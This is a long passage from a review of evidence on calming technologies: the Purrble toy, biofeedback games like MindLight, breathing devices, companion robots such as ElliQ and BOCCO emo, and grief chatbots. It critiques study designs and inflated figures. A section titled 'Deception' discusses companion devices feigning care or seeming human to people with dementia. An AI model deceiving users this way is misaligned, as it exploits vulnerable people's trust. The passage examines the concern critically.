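The comparison group answered advertisements with pictures of Purrble but had to wait until the end of the study to get one. Their emotion regulation and depression scores hardly changed, although people commonly improve somewhat without treatment. Disappointment may have kept some of them from improving, which would exaggerate Purrble's benefit. The researchers did not measure participants' expectations.

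Other features of the larger trial are reassuring. Only 12 people were missing from the final surveys, and adjusting for the number of surveys each person completed made little difference to the results. Williams, Rhodes and colleagues changed their planned statistical test before analysing the data, but the new test was stricter in one respect, because it allowed for the possibility that Purrble did harm.

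The researchers also estimate that difficulties with emotion regulation fell by about 0.27 points a week in the Purrble group. A gradual improvement would fit the idea that people slowly learn to calm themselves, whereas a novelty effect should fade. But the researchers fitted a straight line to the weekly scores, which can't show whether most of the fall came early or late. Everyone in the Purrble group still had the toy when the trial ended, and nobody has tested whether the benefit would last without it.

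There is little evidence on how much people need to use Purrble either. Unlike the prototype, the commercial version doesn't record touches, and the team plans to publish its analysis of engagement separately. Slovak is also an author of all five completed studies described here. He was a paid adviser to Committee for Children, which owns the Purrble brand, until December 2024, though he has no financial stake in the toy. Neither the charity nor the manufacturer had access to the larger trial's data. A trial by researchers who didn't help design Purrble would still make the findings more convincing.

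The most useful next step would be a trial comparing Purrble with a dummy toy. An ordinary plush animal with the same story would test whether Purrble's electronics add anything to softness and the idea of caring for a creature. If Purrble did better, that could still be because vibrations are pleasant, whether or not they respond to touch. A toy whose heartbeat slowed on a timer would help to separate those explanations. If it worked as well as Purrble, the benefit would not depend on the user's touch slowing the heartbeat.

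## Games, breathing devices and shared body signals

Games and devices that work on the body can calm people for a few minutes, and children who played one game were still less anxious six months later. As with Purrble, it is less clear that the responsive part causes the benefit, because ordinary games and plain breathing exercises have often done about as well. A smaller group of designs lets people share a heartbeat or a point of view. Sharing in this way can make people feel closer or think about each other more, but the evidence that it changes their later behavior is mixed.

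### Games that reward the player for calming down

Biofeedback shows people a signal from their own body, such as heart rate, so that they can learn to control it. A biofeedback game makes the player's progress depend on that signal. RAGE-Control, which its designers intended as an addition to therapy for anger, works like this:

1. A sensor tracks the player's heart rate while aliens attack the player's spaceship.
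2. If the heart rate rises too high, the ship fires only blanks.
3. The player has to calm down, for example by breathing slowly.
4. Once the heart rate falls, the guns work again.

The aliens add mild pressure as well as fun, so the player practises calming down while something exciting is happening. Darabi, Silber and colleagues (2025), in *Biofeedback-based Digital Games and Well-being in Childhood*, found 16 studies of ten such games. The table shows how some of these games penalise tension. It also includes MindLight, which falls outside their review because it measures brain activity.

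| Game | What the sensor measures | What happens when the player is tense |
|---|---|---|
| Mightier | heart rate | smoke hides the falling fruit the player has to slice |
| Dojo | heart rate | puzzles become harder, such as a maze with an angry spirit |
| emWave | heart rate and breathing | the player's racing car slows down |
| DEEP | breathing | the player moves less easily through an underwater world |
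| MindLight | brain activity | the light that protects the player's character weakens |

In the video game MindLight, a boy called Arty has to rescue his grandmother from the evil forces in her mansion. According to *The effect of the video game Mindlight on anxiety symptoms in children*, the game treats alpha waves, a kind of brain wave, as a sign of relaxation. It also uses techniques from therapy, making children face frightening scenes and practise turning their attention away from threats. The brain-wave headset is therefore only one of several features that could help.

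*Preventing Childhood Anxiety Disorders* (Schoneveld, Lichtwarck-Aschoff and Granic, 2017) compared the game MindLight with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question anxious thoughts and face feared situations. The researchers randomly assigned 174 unusually anxious children from eight Dutch primary schools to six hours of the game or eight group sessions of CBT. On a scale from 0 to 3, average anxiety in the MindLight group fell from 0.98 to 0.74 by the end of the programme and to 0.58 six months later. In the CBT group, it fell from 0.99 to 0.75 and then to 0.64. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the two falls as equivalent if they differed by no more than 0.16 points, and the actual difference was much smaller.

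This is a good result for the game, because master's students supervised it while psychologists led the CBT. However, the trial had no untreated group, so natural recovery may account for part of the improvement. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because earlier trials found small to moderate benefits from similar CBT programmes.

### Does the sensor add anything to play?

Comparing a biofeedback game with an ordinary one is a stricter test of the sensor. *Game-based digital therapeutics for children and adolescents* describes a trial in which 109 autistic children and teenagers with raised anxiety played either the biofeedback game MindLight or the puzzle game Triple Town. Ashley, Charlton and colleagues (2026) report in *Video and App-Based Games for Youth Emotion Regulation* that parents of the MindLight players saw a significant fall in their children's anxiety. The children's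 own ratings did not improve significantly more than those of the Triple Town players.

Dojo did no better than a commercial game in a school trial with 138 adolescents. Darabi and colleagues give the effect size for anxiety as 0.08, which is negligible. They list a much larger effect of 1.85 on momentary distress for the game Wild Divine, from a pilot study with 30 participants and no comparison group. The games and the participants differed, but the lack of a comparison group probably explains much of the difference in effect sizes.

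An ordinary game may itself be calming, because any absorbing game gives a worried child something else to think about. A biofeedback game that does no better than an ordinary one may therefore still help. In one study that Ashley and colleagues reviewed, young people's mood improved and their tension fell after 20 minutes of casual games such as Bejeweled 2.

Some evidence is more favourable to biofeedback. In a blinded trial of RAGE-Control with 40 people aged 10 to 17, players became less aggressive and less oppositional than the comparison group, with medium to large effects, but their anger did not differ reliably. Expectation doesn't seem to explain the benefits of these games. Ashley and colleagues describe an experiment that varied whether young people knew MindLight was supposed to be therapeutic, and knowing this did not make the game more calming.

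DEEP isolates breathing better than MindLight because it has no enemies to fight or goals to reach. *Exploring the added value of virtual reality biofeedback game DEEP* describes a waistband that measures deep breathing from the diaphragm but barely registers shallow breathing from the upper chest. A circle in front of the player widens and narrows with each breath, and the corals grow and shrink, so the player can immediately see whether they are breathing deeply enough.

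When researchers compared DEEP, a virtual reality biofeedback game, with an ordinary guided breathing exercise, anxiety fell by a similar amount in both groups. This suggests that slow breathing accounts for most of the reduction. *Efficacy of a Virtual Reality Biofeedback Game (DEEP) to Reduce Anxiety* (2020) followed eight pupils, whose anxiety fell slightly while they used the game. According to Ashley and colleagues, the improvement did not last.

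The game could still be useful if it reaches people who would never do a breathing exercise. *The Effect of the Virtual Reality–Based Biofeedback Intervention DEEP on Stress* (2025) makes this case for patients in secure psychiatric hospitals, many of whom struggle with treatments based on reading and talking. *The use of virtual reality in forensic‐correctional psychiatric settings* (2026) summarises interviews and focus groups with 13 such patients and 24 staff. Most found DEEP fun and immersive, though five staff members worried about using it with patients prone to psychosis. If DEEP's advantage is that people enjoy it, trials should measure how much people practise as well as how calm they feel. Only a few of the 33 studies that Ashley and colleagues reviewed reported how much participants had played.

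A review of 33 studies concludes that young people don't need biofeedback to benefit from a game. Adventure games and games built around challenges produced positive results most often. However, this comparison only counts studies with positive results, and the researchers in 19 of the 33 studies considered their own samples small. The games also differed in many other ways.

In *Evaluating the Role of Breathing Guidance on Game-Based Interventions for Relaxation Training*, Gummidela, da Cunha Silva and Gutierrez-Osuna (2021) compared four groups. One group saw their own breathing rate on a screen, another followed a fixed rhythm, and two more did the same things inside a game. Comparing the groups can show whether responsiveness helps, whether play helps, and whether they work better together. But the laboratory experiment had only 30 participants, seven or eight per group, and would need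 to be much larger to detect anything but a very big difference.

### Slow rhythms in the hand or on the wrist

A device that pulses slowly could calm someone through entrainment, in which a rhythm in the body synchronizes with one outside it. It could also work by changing what the person believes. Someone who feels a slow pulse on their wrist may mistake it for their own heartbeat and conclude that they are calm, or may expect a calming device to work.

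False heartbeat devices rely on the first of these beliefs. EmotionCheck is a wristband that gives wearers a slow false heartbeat. When its designers tested it on 67 people in 2016, the false heartbeat kept wearers less anxious than a control group. *Boostmeup* describes a later version for smartwatches. In an experiment with 72 people, those who felt a slow pulse during a high-pressure maths test became less anxious and scored better. Their heart rate variability also rose, which is often a sign of relaxation. This suggests that the device affected their bodies as well as their questionnaire answers, but it doesn't show that their hearts slowed to match the pulse.

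People may not accept every false signal. In *An interoceptive illusion of effort induced by false heart-rate feedback*, Iodice, Porciello and colleagues gave cyclists false information about their heart rates. The researchers could easily make exercise feel harder than it was, but had difficulty making it feel easier. If anxiety works the same way, a slow false heartbeat might not calm someone whose heart is obviously pounding.

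Breathing is easier to influence, because people can control it. Haynes, Lywood and colleagues (2022), in *A calming hug*, built a large cushion that inflates and deflates like a slowly breathing chest. They tested it on 129 people who had just learned they would soon answer maths questions aloud in front of others. For about eight minutes, participants hugged the cushion, listened to a guided breathing meditation or sat quietly in a bare room.

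Just before the test, average anxiety was 32.8 with the cushion, 33.4 with the meditation and 39.1 in the group that sat quietly. The difference between the cushion and quiet groups was 0.65 standard deviations. In the quiet group, people who were usually nervous about exams became more anxious as the test approached, but this pattern did not appear in the cushion group. After the test, everyone calmed down, and a second session with the cushion made no significant difference. The cushion therefore seems to help with anxiety about an upcoming event, at least compared with just waiting for it.

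Haynes and colleagues did not test a cushion that stayed still, so hugging something soft could account for the whole effect. They also did not measure whether participants breathed in time with the moving cushion. Some participants said they had wanted to follow its rhythm, and three found it hard to follow.

*Haptically Experienced Animacy Facilitates Emotion Regulation*, a 2026 experiment, supplies part of the missing comparison. Thirty people stroked a furry robot on their laps for 75 seconds at a time, with it either moving or switched off. When the robot "breathed", their heart rates were about one beat per minute lower and their feelings were more pleasant. Anxiety ratings also fell reliably more with one of the two moving versions, by 0.7 points on a scale from 6 to 24. Movement therefore seems to add a little to the effect of softness. Nobody in the experiment was under stress, so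 there may have been little anxiety to relieve.

The two moving versions also provide a rough test of whether people relax through entrainment, which here means breathing in time with the robot. One version breathed nine times a minute and had a slow heartbeat, while the other breathed 20 times a minute and had no heartbeat. Adults at rest usually take 12 to 20 breaths a minute, so entrainment should have made the slow version more relaxing, but the researchers found no reliable difference. The trials may have been too short to reveal one, and the breathing sensor's data were too noisy to use.

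Other devices do change breathing. *The Impact of a Technology-Assisted, Two-Month Breathing Exercise Intervention on Daily Affect* (2026) cites a trial in which the handheld pacers Moonbird and Core slowed the breathing of highly stressed people. Users follow the rhythm on purpose, so this is closer to a guided exercise than to automatic entrainment.

Breathing devices may make people feel better for reasons other than the change in breathing. Haynes and colleagues discuss an experiment by Miri and colleagues in which 97 people wore a vibrating pacer on the abdomen. The pacer changed their breathing, and they reported less anxiety. But their skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal, did not fall as expected, and the changes in breathing did not account for the drop in anxiety. Participants could have felt less anxious because they expected the device to help, or because following it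 distracted them. To separate these explanations, researchers could give everyone the same description of the device and vary only the rhythm.

The evidence for fidget toys is much weaker. Zhang, Hua and Zhang (2026), in *Venting & Fidgeting Stress-Relief Toys*, gave 36 students six toys to handle for 30 seconds each. Stress fell significantly with all three toys meant for repetitive fiddling, but with only one of the three meant for squeezing or smashing. Students still tended to prefer the squeezing and smashing toys. The study had no control condition and compared every toy with the same stress rating from before the experiment, so stress may have fallen just because students settled in. The toys were also ordinary ones, and a "smart" fidget object with sensors would need to outperform them to justify its electronics.

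### Calm now or a skill for later

Most of these studies measure whether people feel calmer during or just after use, which is different from whether they later become better at calming themselves without the device. *Designing for Emotion Regulation Interventions* (Slovak, Antle and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 36 papers on emotion regulation technology from 2009 to 2021. In 31 of them, the system was designed on the assumption that people would need to keep using it and would lose the benefit without it. Only five aimed to teach a skill that people could still use without the device.

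These figures describe what the designers intended, so the other 31 systems may still have taught something. But few of the studies could have detected a lasting skill. Only nine of the 36 papers tested a robust system ready for wide use, and many of the rest were early explorations of a prototype. Slovak and colleagues conclude that the field lacks substantial evidence on long-term effects. In the newer research on games, eight of the studies in Ashley and colleagues' review also listed the lack of longer follow-up as a limitation.

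Needing a device permanently isn't always a problem. People are happy to keep wearing glasses, for example, even though glasses don't improve their underlying eyesight. Dependence matters more for a child who can't take a virtual reality headset into an exam, or for anyone who begins to feel unable to cope without the device. Researchers could test for it by giving people a device for several weeks, taking it away, and then comparing how they handle stress with how a control group does. This would also show whether some people cope worse once the device is gone.

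The MindLight trial comes closest to showing that children can learn a skill from a game and use it in daily life. Months after they stopped playing, the children reported less anxiety on a final questionnaire about everyday fears, such as being afraid of the dark, and their parents also reported that the children were less anxious. Schoneveld and colleagues think the children had learned to control their physical reactions to fear. However, at the end of the programme, children rated MindLight as less relevant to daily life than CBT (2.1 against 3.0 out of 4). The trial also had no untreated group, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from a new skill.

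Most of the biofeedback games and slow-rhythm devices worked on response modulation, usually through breathing. Slovak and colleagues suggest that this focus might limit what many devices teach, because successful clinical programmes tend to teach several strategies. Someone who can breathe slowly may still need to learn when to leave an argument or how to question a frightening thought.

### Sharing a heartbeat or a point of view

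Some designers use body signals to connect people. Significant Otter, an app for the Apple Watch and iPhone, turns each partner's heart rate into an animated otter that the other can respond to, for instance with a hug. Neuroscience News reports that researchers tested it in April and May 2020 with 20 couples separated by the pandemic. The couples used the app with and without heart sensing, and found communication easier and more authentic with the sensing on.

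This is evidence that couples felt closer, but it doesn't establish that they understood each other better. A fast pulse could come from excitement, fear or climbing stairs. To test understanding, researchers could ask people to guess what their partner was feeling, with and without the heart rate, and check the guesses against the partner's own account.

In the game CALMS, two family members steer spaceships and can deflect asteroids only while both of their heart rates stay low, so each has a reason to help the other calm down. Between games, researchers talk with them about how they are getting on. Social functioning improved in a trial with eight participants, but the trial had no comparison group, and the conversations may have helped more than the game.

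*Building long-term empathy* (2018) notes that virtual reality (VR) had been called the "ultimate empathy machine" three years earlier because it lets people experience events from someone else's position. Whether VR increases empathy is hard to test, partly because the word has so many meanings. *Expanding the empirical study of virtual reality beyond empathy to compassion* (2024) cites a review that found 43 definitions. People can also understand or share another person's feelings without helping them.

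van Loon, Bailenson and colleagues (2018), in *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others*, separated understanding from action. They told 180 students that they would play games for real money with another student. Beforehand, some experienced a day in that student's life in VR, some experienced a different person's day, and some did a neutral activity in VR. Those who had seen their partner's day became more inclined to consider the partner's point of view. Seeing a stranger's day had no such effect, so the experience did not make people more empathetic in general. Nor did it change how they behaved in the games.

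*Building long-term empathy* found a more encouraging result for behaviour. People who experienced becoming homeless in VR felt no more empathy than people who only imagined it, but more of them signed a petition supporting homeless people. Signing a petition is easier than giving up money, which may be why the two studies' results differ. VR might also have influenced how people wanted to appear to the researchers.

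Taking another person's perspective can also backfire. *Disrupting the "empathy machine"* (2022) distinguishes imagining how another person feels from imagining how one would feel in their place. The first tends to produce concern for that person, while the second can also produce distress, which people may try to relieve for their own sake. Taking the perspective of someone seen as a competitor can make people less empathetic.

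## Robots and voice agents for lonely older people

Older people who live alone or in care homes often have few people to turn to, so a companion device might help them more than it helped the younger adults in the chatbot trials. A few small trials suggest that robots can make older people somewhat less lonely over several weeks. But most studies have no comparison group, and in one of the better trials, human operators wrote much of what the robot said. The most quoted figure in the field, a 95% cut in loneliness from a robot called ElliQ, comes from surveys of its users.

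### Robot animals in care homes

Paro, the robot seal, and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, react to people but can't hold a conversation. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) summarises three randomised trials of robots in care facilities. Residents became less lonely with Paro in one trial and with AIBO in another. In the third, loneliness did not change significantly with Pepper, a humanoid robot.

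The Paro result looks large, with the groups differing by 7 points on the 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, or about 0.7 standard deviations. But *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) reports that the trial had only 20 people in each group, so the difference has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way. The AIBO trial had only 13 people per group. The Pepper trial had 23 people in total and lasted two weeks, so it could easily have missed a real benefit.

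In a care home, someone usually has to bring the robot, switch it on and put it away, and that person's attention might ease loneliness too. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)*, a long-term care trial from Shanghai Jiao Tong University School of Medicine, partly controls for this by giving both groups the same robot, LOVOT. It moves around and initiates interaction in one group, while in the other it sits still and responds only to touch. The comparison should show whether the active behaviour matters, but not whether either version is better than a soft toy.

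### BOCCO emo and the people behind it

BOCCO emo is a small talking robot from the Japanese company Yukai Engineering. Murayama and Takase tested it with 73 people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo and had reported feeling lonely. They randomly assigned 36 to have the robot for four weeks and 37 to go without. The 68 who finished were 82 years old on average, and 64 of them were women.

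Loneliness fell by 3.7 points on the UCLA scale with the robot and by 0.6 points without it, a net benefit of 3.1 points (95% interval 0.4 to 5.9), or about 0.28 standard deviations. Psychological wellbeing also improved slightly more in the robot group, but the difference in depression could be due to chance.

The researchers had planned for a difference of 7 points, based on the Paro trial. They suggest that the benefit was smaller because Japanese people tend to suppress negative emotions, or because participants lived independently rather than in a care home. Alternatively, the Paro trial may have overestimated the benefit, as small trials with striking results often do.

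BOCCO emo was partly a way to communicate with other people. Participants left voice messages about their day or their worries, and trained operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote sympathetic replies for the robot to speak. Relatives could also send messages through the robot from their phones. Only the morning and evening greetings, quizzes and reminders were automatic. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day.

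The trial therefore tested a package of human attention, family contact, reminders and a robot. Murayama and Takase expect the results to apply to fully automatic robots too, because users of those robots describe similar experiences. This is doubtful, since some of their participants felt that the conversations were authentic because people had written them. The programme of short phone calls mentioned earlier also reduced loneliness without a robot. To find out what BOCCO emo adds, researchers could have the same operators send the same messages by phone to a comparison group.

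Participants' expectations may also have affected the results, because they knew whether they had a robot, and staff from SECOM, one of the companies providing the service, delivered the questionnaires. However, the recruitment flyers invited people to talk with a robot and did not emphasise loneliness, so participants had less reason to guess which answers the researchers hoped for.

Voice assistants can also work partly by connecting people. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a study in which 34 people over 50 who lived alone used an Amazon Echo for three months. Loneliness fell slightly, and it fell more among those whose Echo had a screen for video calls. One man called a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. The study had no control group, so the device may not have caused the fall. If it did, talking to relatives may have helped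 more than talking to Alexa.

### Two meta-analyses with different comparisons

Two recent meta-analyses, which each combine the results of several studies into one estimate, cover robots and talking devices for older people. The second is *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026). The table gives both results as improvements in loneliness, in standard deviations.

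| | Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | Satake and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled for loneliness | 19 | 10 |
| Devices | robot pets, humanoid robots, voice assistants | robots and programs that converse |
| People with dementia | included | excluded |
| Comparison | control group in 8 studies, before and after in 11 | before and after in all 10 |
| Improvement (95% interval) | 0.59 (0.26 to 0.92) | 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) |

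The two reviews share some studies, including the Pepper trial and the Amazon Echo study, so their figures are not independent. Satake and colleagues estimated how much people changed while they had a device, whereas Mehrabi and Ghezelbash combined that kind of change with differences between groups. Only 201 of the 1,083 participants in Mehrabi and Ghezelbash's review were in control groups.

Studies with a control group found larger benefits here than the other studies did (0.88 standard deviations, compared with 0.40), although controlled studies usually find smaller ones. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash take this as a sign that rigorous studies are better at capturing the true effect. The type of participant may be a better explanation. Seven of the eight controlled studies, compared with six of the other 11, took place in care homes, hospitals or similar institutions, where the benefits tended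 to be larger. One study of a robotic cat, with 36 hospital patients in Turkey, found an exceptionally large effect and supplied four of the 20 results from controlled studies.

The paper also seems to contain a misprint. It gives the 95% interval for the controlled studies as −1.71 to 0.042, where negative numbers mean less loneliness. That interval includes zero, so the result shouldn't be statistically significant, but the reported p-value is 0.042. The estimate, −0.878, should be in the middle of the interval and is 0.83 above the lower limit, so the upper limit should be about −0.04 and is probably missing its minus sign. With the sign restored, the result is just significant, but the true average effect could be anything from almost nothing to an implausibly large benefit.

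Publication bias may also have inflated the estimate. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing. They argue that strongly negative results would naturally be scarce because robots are unlikely to make people much lonelier, but the missing studies could be ones that found no change in loneliness.

The reviews also differ in how they rate the studies' quality. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash rated 15 of their 19 as moderate to high quality, after removing checklist items on blinding and on whether recruiters could foresee which group the next person would join. The next assignment can be hidden from a recruiter even though a robot can't be hidden from its user. Satake and colleagues used a different checklist and rated only one of their 17 studies as high quality. None of the 17 had blinded outcome assessment. Lady Davis Institute's *Humanoid Robot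 vs Treatment as Usual for Loneliness*, a planned trial of 74 care home residents, would have used blinded outcome assessment, but its registry entry now lists it as withdrawn.

These reviews also contain little evidence about current technology. Only one of the 17 studies used a large language model, and Satake and colleagues could not include it in their pooled estimate because its paper lacked the averages they needed. Satake's *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (2026), a newer study in the UK and Japan, examined whether older people found such a robot acceptable, but not whether it made them less lonely.

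Physical robots did somewhat better than other devices in the analysis by Satake and colleagues (0.48 against 0.27), but the robot figure came from four studies, and the true effect could be close to zero. One theory is that a body makes a device easier to treat as a companion. Users of Hyodol, a talking robot in the shape of a doll, spontaneously called it a "grandchild" or "companion", but this doesn't establish that the robot's body made anyone less lonely. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, note that many studies of technologies for companionship and belonging focus on usability and acceptance instead of measuring loneliness directly.

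### How before-and-after scores exaggerate the benefit

For each study, Satake and colleagues calculated a standardised mean change:

standardised mean change = (average before − average after) ÷ standard deviation of individual changes

Suppose, for example, that 40 lonely people receive a robot and their average loneliness score falls from 50 to 46. If the standard deviation of their individual changes is 10, the standardised mean change is 0.4. Another 40 people receive nothing, but their average still falls from 50 to 47. With the same standard deviation, their change is 0.3, so the robot's benefit is only 0.1.

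Now suppose ten research teams run the same study and a meta-analysis pools results from only the robot groups. The pooled result is 0.4, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 0.5. This interval excludes the true benefit of 0.1, though it is narrow enough to make the result look reliable. Pooling averages out random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that all ten studies share.

The exaggeration isn't always that large. In the BOCCO emo trial, the robot group's score fell by 3.7 points and the control group's by only 0.6, so 3.1 points of the fall remained after the subtraction. When a study has no control group, readers can't tell whether the exaggeration is small, as in that trial, or large, as in the invented one.

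The divisor can also change the result. None of the studies in the review reported how closely people's scores before and after were correlated, so Satake and colleagues assumed a correlation, r, of 0.5. The standard deviation of the changes then follows from the standard deviations before (SD₁) and after (SD₂):

standard deviation of changes = √(SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × r × SD₁ × SD₂)

The published figures from the BOCCO emo trial imply a correlation of about 0.8. The robot group's standardised mean change is 0.59 when calculated with the actual standard deviation of the changes, but only 0.36 with the assumed correlation. Satake and colleagues also tried correlations of 0.3 and 0.7 and report that their pooled results were stable. The lack of control groups is therefore a more serious weakness than the assumed correlation, and it is why they advise caution about the clinical importance of their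 estimates.

The results for depression need the same caution. Scores fell by an average of 1.3 points on a 15-point scale, but one person's score would have to change by about 2 points for the change to be distinguishable from noise.

### Where ElliQ's 95% comes from

ElliQ is a tabletop robot, shaped rather like a lamp, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It starts conversations, gives reminders, plays games and makes video calls. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* gives the price as $60 a month plus a $250 enrolment fee, though agencies in several American states provide it free.

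The company announced in August 2023 that ElliQ had reduced loneliness for 95.9% of the people who answered a survey. Andruszkiewicz (2023) explains in *The Results Are In* that the survey went to 278 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, and 173 completed it. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as unimproved, about 166 of the 278 people improved, or 60%.

Some of the people who didn't answer the survey had probably benefited, so 60% may be too low. But Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, found that non-respondents had used the robot on fewer days than respondents. The survey also left out anyone who gave up on ElliQ in the first month. And because there was no control group, we couldn't know how many people would have felt less lonely without the robot, even if everyone had answered.

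Broadbent and colleagues, who include the company's chief executive, report a lower figure from what appears to be the same survey. Of the 173 respondents, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with ElliQ. They make up half of everyone asked. The 95.9% may also include people who agreed only somewhat. In the same survey, 74% reported a better quality of life, or 90% when the researchers included those who answered "somewhat better".

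ElliQ itself presented the survey questions, so people who had grown fond of it may have been reluctant to give it a bad review. The survey also relied on people's own judgment of the robot's effect rather than comparing loneliness scores from before and after, so it can't show how much less lonely anyone became.

This last point has caused the most confusion. A similar figure comes from the New York State Office for the Aging, which had data on 107 ElliQ users, some of whom were also among the 173. In Fortune (2023), a New York official said that 95% of users reported a reduction in loneliness. Small (2026), in *'She Makes Me Laugh'*, turns this into a robot "reducing loneliness by 95%", which is a different claim. On the UCLA scale, which has a minimum of 20, someone who fell from 50 to 49 could truthfully report a reduction, but a 95% reduction would require a fall to about 21.

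The survey had no randomised controls, although Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics' ElliQ provides companionship*, mentions them, and Andruszkiewicz calls the respondents "a randomized group of users". Broadbent told Demaitre that the company had mainly run the study itself and that a randomised trial should come next.

### A completed trial with no results in print

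A randomised trial of ElliQ had finished four years earlier. Its registry entry, Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* (2019), lists it as running from March 2019 to July 2020. Researchers at Baycrest, a Canadian centre for older people's care, and a partner in San Francisco assigned people aged 70 or over who lived alone to ElliQ or a waiting list for eight weeks. The main outcome was the UCLA loneliness score, so the trial could have provided much of what the company's survey lacked.

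The trial's results do not seem to have been published. *Interaction with ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Companion Robot among Older People* (Kang, Kim and Pelish, 2026) states that no study had assessed ElliQ's benefit for older adults. *How AI can help alleviate loneliness and dementia in seniors* (Desai, 2026) summarises a CTV Your Morning interview in which the trial's lead investigator, neuroscientist Allison Sekuler, discussed ElliQ. The article mentions no trial results.

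Disappointing findings are only one possible reason. Baycrest planned to recruit 100 people but enrolled 54. With about 27 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of at least roughly 7 or 8 points. Its final months also coincided with the first wave of COVID-19, which would have affected loneliness in both groups and made home visits difficult.

Kang and colleagues interviewed nine people who had received ElliQ free from a local agency. Participants said it relieved loneliness but did not improve their physical health. Two had returned it, partly over privacy concerns. A survey limited to continuing users would have excluded them.

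### Deception

One objection to these devices is that they relieve loneliness by pretending to care. ElliQ may greet its owner warmly after a trip without having missed them. Many owners understand this and enjoy the greeting anyway, much as people enjoy a film. The objection is more serious when someone believes that the device is alive or that a person is speaking. In the interview that Desai summarised, Sekuler raised this concern about Amical, a telephone that lets people with dementia talk to a human-sounding AI agent.

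If people with dementia benefit from a companion device, a mistaken belief about it might be part of the reason. The benefit would then depend on deception, so evidence that the device works can't settle whether the deception is acceptable. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found no reliable difference in benefit between people with and without cognitive impairment, though the estimate was imprecise. Self-rated loneliness may also be less accurate in people with dementia, which makes any benefit harder to confirm.

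Deception doesn't seem to be necessary for everyone. Some BOCCO emo users knew that human operators were writing the replies and valued the robot more for it. The title of an article in Asian Scientist, *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026), suggests that older people may even prefer honesty. Researchers could test the effect of honesty by randomly assigning people to a companion that regularly reminds them it is a machine or one that doesn't, and comparing their loneliness after a few months.

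### Replacing people or bringing them together

The other main objection is that robots could replace human contact. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash warn that people may end up "alone together", the psychologist Sherry Turkle's phrase for being connected to technology but emotionally cut off from others. Relatives could make this worse by visiting less if they think the robot is keeping someone company.

There is some evidence of the opposite. In the ElliQ survey, 56% of respondents agreed that the robot helped them connect with other people. One owner told AARP that she had met new people since getting hers. One BOCCO emo user introduced the robot to her friends, which gave them something new to talk about, and another enjoyed talking to her daughter and grandchildren through it. A robot can therefore prompt human contact, though these accounts don't show that it usually does.

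The BOCCO emo trial measured human contact directly. Participants in both groups met or phoned friends and relatives about 37 times a month, and this barely changed. The difference between the groups was 0.1 contacts, with a 95% interval from 7.6 fewer to 7.8 more. The robot therefore didn't replace or add much human contact over four weeks, although a change of up to a fifth in either direction remains possible. The questions covered meetings, calls, emails and faxes, so they probably missed messages that relatives sent through the robot. Most other studies can't show whether robots affect isolation, because none of the 17 that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a validated measure of it.

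A robot that encourages its owner to socialise can also be annoying. Broadbent and colleagues report that ElliQ, which prompts users several times a day, surprised or irritated some of them by doing so. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found such robots intrusive or patronising, or felt that the robots threatened their independence. Broadbent and colleagues think ElliQ best suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active. Those people may benefit most from encouragement, though they may also have chosen a quiet life.

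Short trials are unlikely to detect whether buying robots leads care providers to employ fewer people, because staffing would normally stay the same during the study and any cuts would come later. Sekuler, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash all want robots to supplement human company. But a $60 subscription costs far less than a month of regular visits from a paid carer, so an agency might choose the robot even if visits relieved loneliness more.

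## Chatbots and memorial devices for bereaved people

Many people who talk to a simulation of someone they have lost say it comforts them, and some feel it let them say goodbye or settle an old quarrel. This evidence comes from interviews and short supervised sessions with volunteers. No published controlled trial seems to have tested whether these simulations change how intensely people grieve, so it is unclear whether the comfort speeds recovery, delays it or makes no difference.

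### Memorials that cannot answer

Earlier designers mostly built technology for remembering the dead, not for talking to them. Xygkou and colleagues give several examples. Story Shell was a digital memorial that researchers designed with one bereaved parent. Living Memory Home was a website where people could privately honour someone who had died, away from the audience of social media. Other designers made physical memorials for the home that had some qualities of a ritual.

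These studies were small and exploratory, and a memorial made for one parent can't show how other people would respond. The Living Memory Home study suggested that a safe, private place to express grief made it easier for mourners to socialise normally. Xygkou and colleagues noticed something similar in people who confided in chatbots. Some of a chatbot's benefit may therefore come from privacy rather than from its replies.

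### Seven choices in designing a simulation

Meredith Ringel Morris and Jed Brubaker call simulations of the dead "generative ghosts" and have identified seven choices that anyone making one faces. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (Manning, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) summarises these choices.

| Design choice | What the maker has to decide |
|---|---|
| Provenance | whether the person creates or authorises the simulation, or someone else does |
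| Deployment timeline | whether it starts while the person is alive or only after the death |
| Anthropomorphism | whether it speaks as the dead person or about them |
| Multiplicity | whether everyone gets the same version or different audiences get different ones |
| Cutoff date | whether it stays as it was or keeps taking in new information |
| Embodiment | whether it is a chatbot on a screen or has a richer or physical form |
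| Representee type | whether it simulates a human or, for example, a pet |

How much say the dead person had depends on how and when the simulation was made. The journalist David Kushner made an avatar of his 92-year-old mother while she was alive, so she could have objected. Most of the mourners researchers have interviewed built theirs after the death, from memories or old messages. The date when a simulation stops receiving new information may matter more for grief itself, because one that keeps receiving information about its user's life can seem to go on living alongside them.

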